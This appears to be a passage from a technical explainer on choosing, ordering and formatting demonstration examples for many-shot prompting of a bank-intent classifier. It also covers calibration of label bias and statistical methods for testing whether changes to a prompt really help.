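A better fixed set would keep the full benefit of caching. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, look for a small set that would train a model in much the same way as the whole dataset:

1. They put a few trainable vectors in front of the input to a small model and train only those vectors on the full dataset, going through it ten times.
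2. At the start and after each pass, they record each example's gradient, which is the direction and strength with which that example would change the vectors.
3. They average the gradients over the full dataset.
4. They build the set one example at a time, always adding the one that brings the set's average gradient closest to the full average.
5. They try up to 32 swaps between chosen and unchosen examples, keeping those that bring the averages closer.

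One method looks for the set of n examples, Dₙ, whose average gradient, G(Dₙ), is closest to that of the full dataset, G(D_N), by minimising ‖G(D_N) − G(Dₙ)‖.

They tested the method on nine datasets covering classification, code generation and semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal command. Compared with random selection of 128 examples, the method raised the average score of Llama 3 70B from 54.0 to 58.9 and that of Qwen2.5 72B from 53.2 to 58.1. One dataset, MNLI, accounts for over 40% of the Qwen gain. The same examples raised scores by 1.3 to 2.3 points on five other large models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.

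A poor choice of examples can lower scores by more than a good choice raises them. Zhang and colleagues also tried the examples that BM25 rated as most similar to the rest of the dataset, a plausible way to find typical ones. The average score for Llama 3 70B fell to 39.8, 14 points below its average with randomly selected examples.

They also compared 128 examples with 1,024 on Qwen2.5 72B, which allows a direct comparison of number and choice. "Chosen" means by gradient matching.

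| Dataset | Task | 128 random | 128 chosen | 1,024 random | 1,024 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 61.6 | 77.3 | 55.1 | 58.9 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation | 86.6 | 87.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 |
| Break | Split a question into steps | 36.7 | 37.1 | 42.1 | 42.2 |
| SMCalFlow | Turn a request into a program | 38.2 | 40.2 | 52.7 | 52.8 |

Choosing better examples changed the score more than adding random ones only on MNLI, where the first column differs more from the second than from the third. On SMCalFlow, 896 more random examples added 14.4 points, while better selection added 1.9. On HellaSwag, the extra examples lowered the score by 8.9 points, and better selection raised it by 1.1. Prompt length doesn't explain why two tasks gained from more examples and two lost, because MNLI lost with the shortest prompt of the four, at roughly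 44,000 tokens. The tasks that gained require output in a special notation that a model can't produce without having seen it, while those that lost draw on general knowledge of language.

Gradient matching took four to five hours for a dataset of 50,000 examples, nearly all of it on eight Nvidia A100 processors. That comes to roughly $120 to $160 at $4 per processor-hour, the rate that Liu and colleagues' 2022 figure implies. The matching only has to be done once, but someone able to do it could also fine-tune a small model.

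Zhang and colleagues also added four retrieved examples to their fixed set of 128. Scores improved further on most datasets, which supports the mixed approach that Golchin and colleagues tested on different models.

### A different number for every query

*AdapShot* treats the best number as a property of each query. An easy message might need four examples, and a confusing one 60. The method works as follows:

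1. It ranks the stored examples by how strongly the model's attention connects them to the query.
2. It puts the top 4 in the prompt and asks whether the model is confident enough to answer. It does the same with the top 8, 12 and 16, all in one pass.
3. For each size, it computes the entropy of the reply, H = −Σ p log p, from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Entropy is high when the two are about equally likely and low when one dominates.
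4. It uses the smallest set whose entropy is below a threshold. If none is, it tries the next four sizes.

For one reading question about the year of an event, the entropy threshold was 0.65. The first four entropies were 0.673, 0.702, 0.704 and 0.667, all above the threshold. With 20, 24, 28 and 32 examples, the entropies were 0.686, 0.688, 0.623 and 0.645. The method therefore used 28 examples, and the model answered correctly.

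A confident "No" has the same low entropy as a confident "Yes", so the rule as written would stop adding examples after either answer. The method still did well on Qwen2.5 7B. The table compares it with the best fixed size between 0 and 1,024 examples, although the longest prompts needed more memory than was available on five of the tasks.

| Task | Best fixed size | Accuracy at that size | *AdapShot* |
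|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,024 | 55.0 | 69.9 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 256 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 256 | 56.0 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 256 | 30.9 | 46.5 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 512 | 45.6 | 79.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 512 | 58.1 | 64.9 |
| MathQA (maths questions) | 256 | 48.3 | 52.4 |

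The method was also about five times faster than a 512-shot prompt. Most of the saving probably came from using fewer examples, because storing and reusing the processed examples cut running time by only 2.5% to 10.7% on three of the tasks. On Llama 3.2 3B, the method did clearly better than the best fixed size on CoLA, but worse on QNLI (51.2% against 57.9%) and very slightly worse on PIQA.

These results don't establish that choosing a separate number of examples for each query helps. *AdapShot* changes which examples are used as well as how many, and its small, relevant sets are compared mostly with large ones. When BM25 chose the examples, GSM8K accuracy was 45.6% with 256 examples and 30.1% with 512, but there is no test with 30. Always using the 30 highest-ranked examples might work just as well. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a hosted model can't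 use it.

### Order

Early language models could be very sensitive to the order of examples. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, took four film reviews labelled positive or negative and tried all 24 orders on models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. Adding more examples didn't reliably reduce the variation. Good orders also didn't carry over between models. One order that scored 88.7% on one size of GPT-2 scored 51.6% on the next size down.

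The order of examples matters because most language models process text from left to right, as Xiang, Yan and colleagues explain in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024). The model processes each example using only the ones before it, so the first has no context from the others and the last has context from all of them. They found that models that can attend in both directions within the examples were less sensitive to order.

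The problem was already smaller in the largest model of 2021. On the film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy across different sets and orders of examples was 10.7 points for a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters and 0.6 points for the one with 175 billion. On a harder task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, it was still 7.3 points for the largest model.

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of example order and example choice on 15 newer models, mostly with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5 nano. For each task, the researchers combined ten sets of 8 to 28 examples with ten orders. On average, accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 points when the examples changed. The two effects were nearly equal on classification, while the choice of examples mattered more on tasks with free-form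 answers. The researchers conclude that order deserves as much attention as selection. But they selected examples at random, so their results show only that swapping one random set for another has little effect, while selecting examples by retrieval or gradient matching can have a much larger one.

Li and colleagues also searched for good example orders by trying up to 128 of them on labelled questions separate from the test. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders on about 250 questions was enough to reach 98% of the best possible accuracy. An order that worked well on one maths dataset was no better than average on another.

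Bertsch and colleagues found that as prompts get longer, the order of examples matters less in classification, but Chung and colleagues found that it can matter more when the examples are worked solutions. Upasani and colleagues report a variation of 2 to 3 points for Banking-77. This is probably an upper limit for the effect of order alone because, according to their appendix, those runs also changed the examples.

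### Frequent and recent labels

The early failures had a fairly simple cause. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found three biases in GPT-3:

- It favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt.
- It favoured labels near the end. After three positive reviews and one negative, it called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
- It favoured words that are common in its training text. On a balanced test with 14 topics, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

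These biases can make one example worse than none. On the 14-topic test, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, and the researchers attribute such drops to the model repeating the example's label. Phi-4-mini behaved the same way when Dikaios and colleagues gave it one example, so the problem still existed in 2026.

Zhao and colleagues correct the bias by asking the model to classify an input with no content, such as "N/A". They then divide each label's probability by the one it got for that input:

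corrected score(y) = p(y | message) / p(y | "N/A")

In one prompt, GPT-3 gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. Dividing each label's probability by its probability for "N/A" corrects for this bias. If a real review gets 60% for positive, its corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, though Lu and colleagues found that it still left a lot of variation between example orders.

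Later work suggests that the biases have weakened but not disappeared. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) tested a family of open models on prompts with four example film reviews, using every unbalanced mix of labels, and found that larger and instruction-tuned models relied less on the more frequent label. In *BiasICL* (2025), however, the rate at which models diagnosed skin cancer or a collapsed lung from medical images rose almost linearly with the share of positive examples.

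The correction has also become harder to apply. Retrieval changes the examples for every query, so the bias has to be estimated again each time, as *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. Labels with several tokens are also a problem. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the original method uses only a label's first token, and describes a separate bias that depends on the label's length. Many of the bank's intents begin with the same word, such as "card", so a correction based on first tokens couldn't distinguish them.

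Models can even learn to associate a label with long or short inputs, an effect studied in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025). If every fraud report in the bank's examples is long, a model may mislabel a short one.

### Wrong labels

In 2022, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* raised the possibility that correct labels hardly matter. In its tests of 12 models on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples, random labels lowered scores by only 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the usual way of prompting. Scores barely rose after eight examples, with or without correct labels.

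That last result fits the distinction between recognising a task and learning one, because the tasks were familiar ones, such as judging sentiment.

The finding doesn't extend to tasks where the labels carry new information. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) argues that models use the pairing of inputs and labels, but have trouble overriding what they learned in training. Its tests included flipped labels, such as "positive" swapped with "negative", and an instruction improved the results on some datasets. Bornschein and colleagues saw the same difficulty with their reversed navigation puzzle, where prompting did very badly and fine-tuning much better.

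*Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* found that faulty examples can also do more harm in a large set. A bank that uses hundreds of examples should check their labels, especially for intents that follow the bank's own rules.

### Separators

Even the character that separates the examples can change a model's score. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 separators, including commas, hash signs and line breaks. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Llama 3.1 70B was about as sensitive as the 8B model.

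One experiment replaced the Banking-77 labels with codes such as "class_00", so that Llama 3.1 8B had to learn what each code meant from the examples. The model scored about 80% with a line break between examples and 20% with a space. In a related lookup task, a line break raised the model's attention to the relevant entry by 25%, which may explain the difference.

These gaps are between the best and worst of 30 separator characters, and few people would separate examples with a question mark. The researchers also pasted the examples into a single message and didn't try to get the best score from any model. In ordinary use, the lesson is to avoid odd separators. Line breaks worked well for all three families of open models. Naming the separator in the instruction also helped, raising Qwen2.5 7B's average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%.

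### A worked prompt

The prompt below applies these findings to four of the bank's payment intents. The messages are made up.

```
Sort the bank message into exactly one of these intents:
pending card payment
declined card payment
card payment not recognised
direct debit not recognised

Solved examples follow, separated by blank lines.

query: I paid by card on Monday and the payment still hasn't cleared.
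intent: pending card payment

query: Who is JLM Retail? I never bought anything from them with my card.
intent: card payment not recognised

query: Declined again!
intent: declined card payment

query: A gym takes £30 a month from me by direct debit. I've never joined a gym, so I'd like to know who set this up.
intent: direct debit not recognised

query: The shop's machine turned my card down, but the app shows the payment as pending.
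intent: declined card payment

query: Unknown direct debit today.
intent: direct debit not recognised

query: There's a pending card payment that I didn't make.
intent: card payment not recognised

query: Still pending.
intent: pending card payment

query: There's a direct debit on my statement that I never agreed to.
intent:
```

Each intent has two examples, so none gains an advantage from being more frequent. The evidence that frequency matters comes mainly from tasks with two labels, where an uneven mix clearly skews the answers. With all 77 intents, the bank should include each one, preferably at least twice, but the results on Banking-77 don't show a need for equal numbers.

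The examples are in mixed order, and the prompt doesn't end with several examples of the same intent. Bertsch and colleagues' result supports this, as does the LongICLBench paper, *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024), which reports that most models did worse when examples were grouped by class. Some could handle only the labels near the end. If the bank has about 250 labelled messages to spare, it can use them to test 16 or more orders and keep the best, but it should repeat the search if it changes the model or the task.

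Every example has the same layout, with a blank line between examples, and the instruction names that separator. Su and colleagues tested single-character separators, so using a blank line extrapolates slightly from their evidence. The examples also come before the new message. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moving five examples after the question changed over 30% of answers on question-answering tasks without making them more accurate, though a few large models did better with the examples after the question.

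Two of the messages are edge cases whose wording fits more than one intent. One describes a payment that is both declined and pending, and the other describes a payment that is both pending and unfamiliar. Including them shows the model which rule the bank applies. The evidence for including them is indirect. Retrieved examples help because they resemble the new message, and these two will be the closest match for the messages that are hardest to sort. Baek and colleagues found no general benefit from using only hard examples, so the prompt also includes plain cases. Three of the four intents have both a short and a longer message, to keep the model from using length as a clue to the intent.

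If the bank has thousands of labelled messages, it can keep this fixed part and add about 20 retrieved examples just before the new message, as Golchin and colleagues did.

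## How to tell a real decline from noise, and how to test a prompt

Studies may disagree about long example sets partly because of how researchers measured performance. A test set is a sample of the questions a model could face, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If accuracy falls by three points as examples are added, the longer prompt may be worse, or the shorter one may have scored higher on those questions by chance.

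Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the size of this error when each answer is simply right or wrong:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error of an accuracy score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test items. About 95% of the time, a score is within two standard errors of the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar items. At 85% accuracy on 250 items, the number Bertsch and colleagues used, the standard error is 2.3 points. At 60% accuracy on 6,000 items, as in the code-translation tests, it is 0.6 points.

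A decline is a difference between two scores, and both have errors. If two prompts were tested on different questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 times that of one score. Using the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because a question that is hard with one prompt is usually hard with the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most tests, the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of a single score. Results from two prompts on one model probably agree more often than results from two models, so this estimate may be too high for comparing prompts.

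### Which published declines are too large to be chance

The table applies Wang's rule to declines from earlier sections and one more from Bertsch and colleagues' results. The fall is the difference, in percentage points, between the best score and the score with the longest prompt. The last column is the fall divided by the standard error.

| Study | Model and task | Test items | Fall | Standard error | Fall in standard errors |
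|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash, code translation | 6,000 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 8.5 |
| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, code translation | 6,000 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, code translation | 6,000 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, 11 "all examples" tasks | up to 2,200 | 37.8 | 1.0 | about 40 |
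| Zou and colleagues | Qwen2 72B, the same tasks | up to 2,200 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ministral 3 8B, maths, none to three examples | 200 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, the same test | 200 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Bertsch and colleagues | Llama-2, TREC with retrieved examples | 250 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Upasani and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA | 448 at most | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
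| Honda and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, MATH500 | 100 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.1 |

Chance alone produces a difference of two standard errors or more about one time in 20. The two larger Gemini drops, the collapse of Llama 3.1 70B and Ministral's drop are all far larger than two standard errors. Three other drops are borderline, and the remaining three could easily be chance.

The true standard errors may be larger than the formula suggests, because it assumes that test items are unrelated. On the DROP reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the standard error was three times what the formula gives. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The code-translation items may also be related, if the same programs appear in several language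 pairs. But even if the standard errors were doubled, the two larger Gemini falls would still exceed three standard errors.

The test size is harder to establish for some of the largest declines. Upasani and colleagues don't say how many Banking-77 messages they used to measure the 16-point fall with similar examples, but by Wang's rule, about 30 would be enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. For the falls of 10 to 37 points that Li and colleagues found on Banking-77, fewer than 75 would be enough. These declines are almost certainly real for the prompts tested, though a different draw of examples might have changed them.

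Tang and colleagues held back 20% of their data for testing, or about 1,220 of the 6,118 requirements in PURE. If we treat F1 like accuracy, the standard error at a score of 85% is about one point, so a decline of less than two points could be chance. PROMISE has roughly an eighth as much text, so the same split would leave perhaps 160 test items, and even a four-point decline could be chance.

Small test sets can also hide real declines. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests with random examples, Mistral-7B's accuracy on TREC fell from 87.3% at its best to 85.0% with the longest prompt, a difference too small to detect reliably with 250 test items. Averaging over ten draws of examples removed some of the noise, but the tests might still have missed a decline the size of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 3.9 points. The finding of no significant declines therefore conflicts less with the code-translation results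 than it seems to.

### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

Models can also answer the same question differently from run to run. Wang calls this *prediction noise*, and calls the error from the choice of questions *data noise*. Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

Zhang and colleagues averaged five runs to measure Qwen3's 3.4-point drop in accuracy, whereas the table's figure assumes one answer per question. Judging only by the spread across those runs, the drop is about 2.8 standard errors, so the examples probably did lower accuracy on those 200 problems. But every run used the same problems, so we can't use the spread to predict how Qwen3 would do on others.

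Having the model answer each question several times can still be an easy way to improve a small test. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that answering each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### How a flat curve gets a peak

Suppose a researcher tests eight set sizes that are equally good. Each score is the true accuracy plus some error, so the highest score usually overstates the true accuracy. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the eight scores is on average 1.4 standard errors too high, or 3.2 points at 85% accuracy on 250 items.

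Using the same test items for every size reduces this bias, because an easy set of questions raises all eight scores together. If the errors have correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5, roughly what Wang's rule implies, reduces it to 1.0 standard error, or 2.3 points.

The highest score is also equally likely to occur at any of the eight sizes, so it will come before the longest prompt seven times out of eight, even though the number of examples makes no difference. A report that "performance peaked and then declined" means little unless it gives the size of the decline.

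A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With eight sizes, the best can be compared with seven others, so the required difference rises from about 2 standard errors to 2.7. With the five sizes in the code-translation tests, it is 2.5. None of the three borderline falls in the table meets this stricter standard, but the large falls do.

The same bias affects claims about the best prompt. Tang and colleagues used each model's curve to choose its best number of examples, then measured performance at that number on the same dataset. Their best result on PROMISE beat the previous record by one point, but choosing the number this way can inflate a score by well over a point.

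Zhang and colleagues show how large the effect can get. They tested methods that have a model repeatedly revise its own prompt and use a validation set to choose which version to keep. One method raised Qwen3's validation score on an instruction-following test by more than 20 points, but raised its score on new test items by only 0.6 points. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the best of these methods significantly beat the best simple prompt in only five.

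### Why two studies' numbers may not be comparable

Even precise measurements can disagree if they measure different things. The table lists the main differences between six of the studies.

| Study | How it counts examples | How it chooses them | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertsch and colleagues | Total | Random or retrieved | Mostly forced to be valid labels | Accuracy |
| Dikaios and colleagues | Total | Random | Forced, using the probability of each label | Accuracy |
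| Upasani and colleagues | Per class on Banking-77 | Random or similar, with or without equal classes | Not stated for Banking-77 | Accuracy |
| Tang and colleagues | Total | Random or similar, taking classes in turn | Free | F1 |
| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | Total | Random | Free | Whether code compiles, and text overlap |
| Zou and colleagues | Tokens in the prompt | Random, repeated if they run out | Free | F1, accuracy or text overlap |

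Repeated examples can make a curve misleading. GPQA has 448 questions, and Zou and colleagues used 200 of them for testing, which leaves at most 248 as examples. Their longest prompts have room for 314 to 580, so the last part of the GPQA curve must show the effect of repeating examples.

Bertsch and colleagues also ran the Llama-2 models without restricting their output to valid labels. Accuracy was lower, especially on tasks with many labels, but the general trends were the same. On Banking-77, accuracy seemed to level off slightly earlier.

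Whether more examples help can depend on the score. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) had models rate how difficult texts are to read. Rank correlation, which measures whether the models put the texts in the right order, rose from 0.603 without examples to 0.646 with one per class, then fell to 0.634 with more. But the share of texts given exactly the right level kept rising up to the largest number of examples tried.

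Averages can also hide opposite trends in different datasets. In the same study, rank correlation fell with every added example on the dataset with the longest texts and rose with every added example on the dataset with the shortest.

Tang and colleagues' results depend on how they average F1 across classes. A weighted average counts common classes more, while a macro average counts every class equally. When Mistral 7B sorted requirements into 12 classes, its weighted F1 stayed steady as examples increased, but its macro F1 rose and then fell. Whether the extra examples hurt Mistral's performance depends on how much the rare classes matter.

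### Testing a prompt

The following procedure avoids most of these problems. It needs several hundred labelled items at least.

1. **Divide the data into three parts.** Take the examples from the first, use the second to choose between prompts, and save the third for one final test. Related items, such as several messages from one customer, should stay in the same part.
2. **Measure a prompt with no examples.** It should have the full instruction, the list of labels and the required format, so that the examples don't get credit for supplying these.
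3. **Double the number of examples each time**, starting from 1 or 2. Doubling covers a wide range with few tests, and going from 10 to 20 examples usually matters more than going from 500 to 510.
4. **Use several random draws at each size.** Shuffle the examples five or more times and take the first n from each shuffle, as Bertsch and colleagues did. This varies both the examples and their order, and each larger set contains the smaller one.
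5. **Compare prompts item by item on the same test items.** Average the results for each item over the draws before taking differences. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that works from item-level results like these.
6. **Decide in advance when to stop.** One reasonable rule is to stop after two doublings in a row add less than they cost, then try one much larger set as a check. Qwen3-14B's whole gain on geometry in Chung and colleagues' tests came between 64 and 128 examples, so a stopping rule can miss a late improvement.
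7. **Run the final test once** on the chosen prompt and its main rivals.

People sometimes lower the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to reduce noise. Miller advises against this because it can change the average score and even increase data noise. It is better to get several answers to each question or, where the model provides them, use the label probabilities.

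The number of test items needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. To detect a difference of δ four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, Miller's formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

Here v is the variance of the item-by-item differences. If the model answers each item once with each prompt, and each answer is right or wrong, v is roughly the share of items it gets right with only one of the two prompts. In Miller's example, v is one-ninth, and detecting a difference of three points requires about 969 items.

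Many tests are much smaller. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) compared three examples with six on a six-class task, where three examples left half the classes without one. That should matter, but the difference in results could not be distinguished from noise using a paired bootstrap, which redraws the test items many times to see how much the difference between two prompts varies. The paper concludes that its sample was too small to settle the question.

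Someone with only a few dozen labelled items probably can't find the best number of examples by testing. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found that choosing a prompt using only the few available examples was barely better than choosing at random, and much worse than choosing with a larger, separate set of examples. Money would be better spent on labelling more items than on running more tests.

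### Signs of trouble that accuracy can hide

It helps to read some of the wrong answers at every set size, since the same fall in accuracy can have different causes and remedies.

- Invalid labels usually mean that the model doesn't know the label space, which a list of labels may fix.
- Broken format can make correct answers look wrong. It can also appear gradually. With 128,000 tokens of examples, Llama 3.1 70B stopped keeping its news summaries to one sentence and added details that weren't in the reference summaries.
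- Copied phrases, names or numbers suggest that the model is answering an example instead of the new item, as Ministral did.
- Several labels for one item, or the same label for nearly every item, can mean that the model has lost track of the task. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 3B often gave one requirement several classes, and its performance got much worse beyond 80 examples.
- Rare classes can disappear while the average still looks acceptable. Gemma 3 4B had an average F1 of 77% on the 12-class task although it never correctly identified a requirement about a program's look and feel.

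Hard items are worth scoring separately. Zou and colleagues found that accuracy began to fall at shorter prompt lengths on difficult maths and symbolic problems than on easy ones, so a test made up mostly of easy items could miss the start of a decline.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank has 3,000 labelled messages. It sets aside 1,500 to use as examples, 500 for choosing a prompt and 1,000 for the final test. Every prompt lists all 77 intents. The results below are invented.

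| Examples | Average accuracy (%) | Range over five draws | Invalid labels per 500 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | one prompt only | 11 |
| 2 | 78.0 | 76.6–79.2 | 9 |
| 4 | 79.0 | 77.4–80.4 | 7 |
| 8 | 80.2 | 78.8–81.4 | 5 |
| 16 | 81.8 | 80.2–83.0 | 3 |
| 32 | 83.6 | 82.4–84.8 | 2 |
| 64 | 85.4 | 84.4–86.4 | 1 |
| 128 | 87.0 | 86.2–87.8 | 1 |
| 256 | 87.6 | 87.0–88.2 | 0 |
| 512 | 87.2 | 86.6–87.8 | 0 |
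| 1,024 | 87.4 | 86.8–88.0 | 0 |

Accuracy peaks at 256 examples and falls by 0.4 points at 512. The standard error at 87% accuracy on 500 messages is 1.5 points, so this fall is not evidence of over-prompting. The early dip with two examples is just as small, and stopping after a single drop would have ended the search there.

The bank estimates that each misrouted message costs it 50 cents. With 27 tokens per example and a cached price of $1 per million tokens, going from 128 to 256 examples adds about 0.35 cents per message. Accuracy would have to rise by 0.7 points to cover that cost, but it rose by only 0.6. The next doubling, to 512, would have to add 1.4 points, but accuracy fell. After two failures in a row, the bank stops doubling and tries 1,024 examples as a check. That set would need to score almost 92% to justify its extra cost over 128 examples, and it scores far lower.

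For the final test, the bank takes the best-scoring draw of 128 examples and the best of 256. It compares the first with the prompt without examples, and then with the second. The standard error comes from counting the messages that only one prompt gets right. If b is the number only the first gets right and c is the number only the second gets right, then

standard error of the difference = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

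The model gets 118 messages right only with the 128-example prompt and 34 right only with the prompt that has no examples. Accuracy is 8.4 points higher with the examples, with a standard error of 1.2 points, so the examples clearly help.

When the bank compares the 128-example prompt with the 256-example prompt, the counts are 31 and 36. The larger set is ahead by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the true difference could plausibly range from 1.1 points in favour of the smaller set to 2.1 in favour of the larger. Measuring a difference of 0.7 points reliably would take about 10,700 test messages, and labelling them would cost far more than the answer is worth to most banks. The best estimate is still below the break-even point, so the bank uses 128 examples.

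The chosen prompt scored 87.8% when the bank selected it and 86.6% in the final test. The bank should report the second figure, because it didn't use the final test's messages to choose the prompt. Before putting the prompt into use, staff should check the intents with the fewest messages. With 1,000 messages and 77 intents, the average intent has only 13 messages, so staff can spot an intent that the model always misses but can't measure the model's accuracy on each intent.
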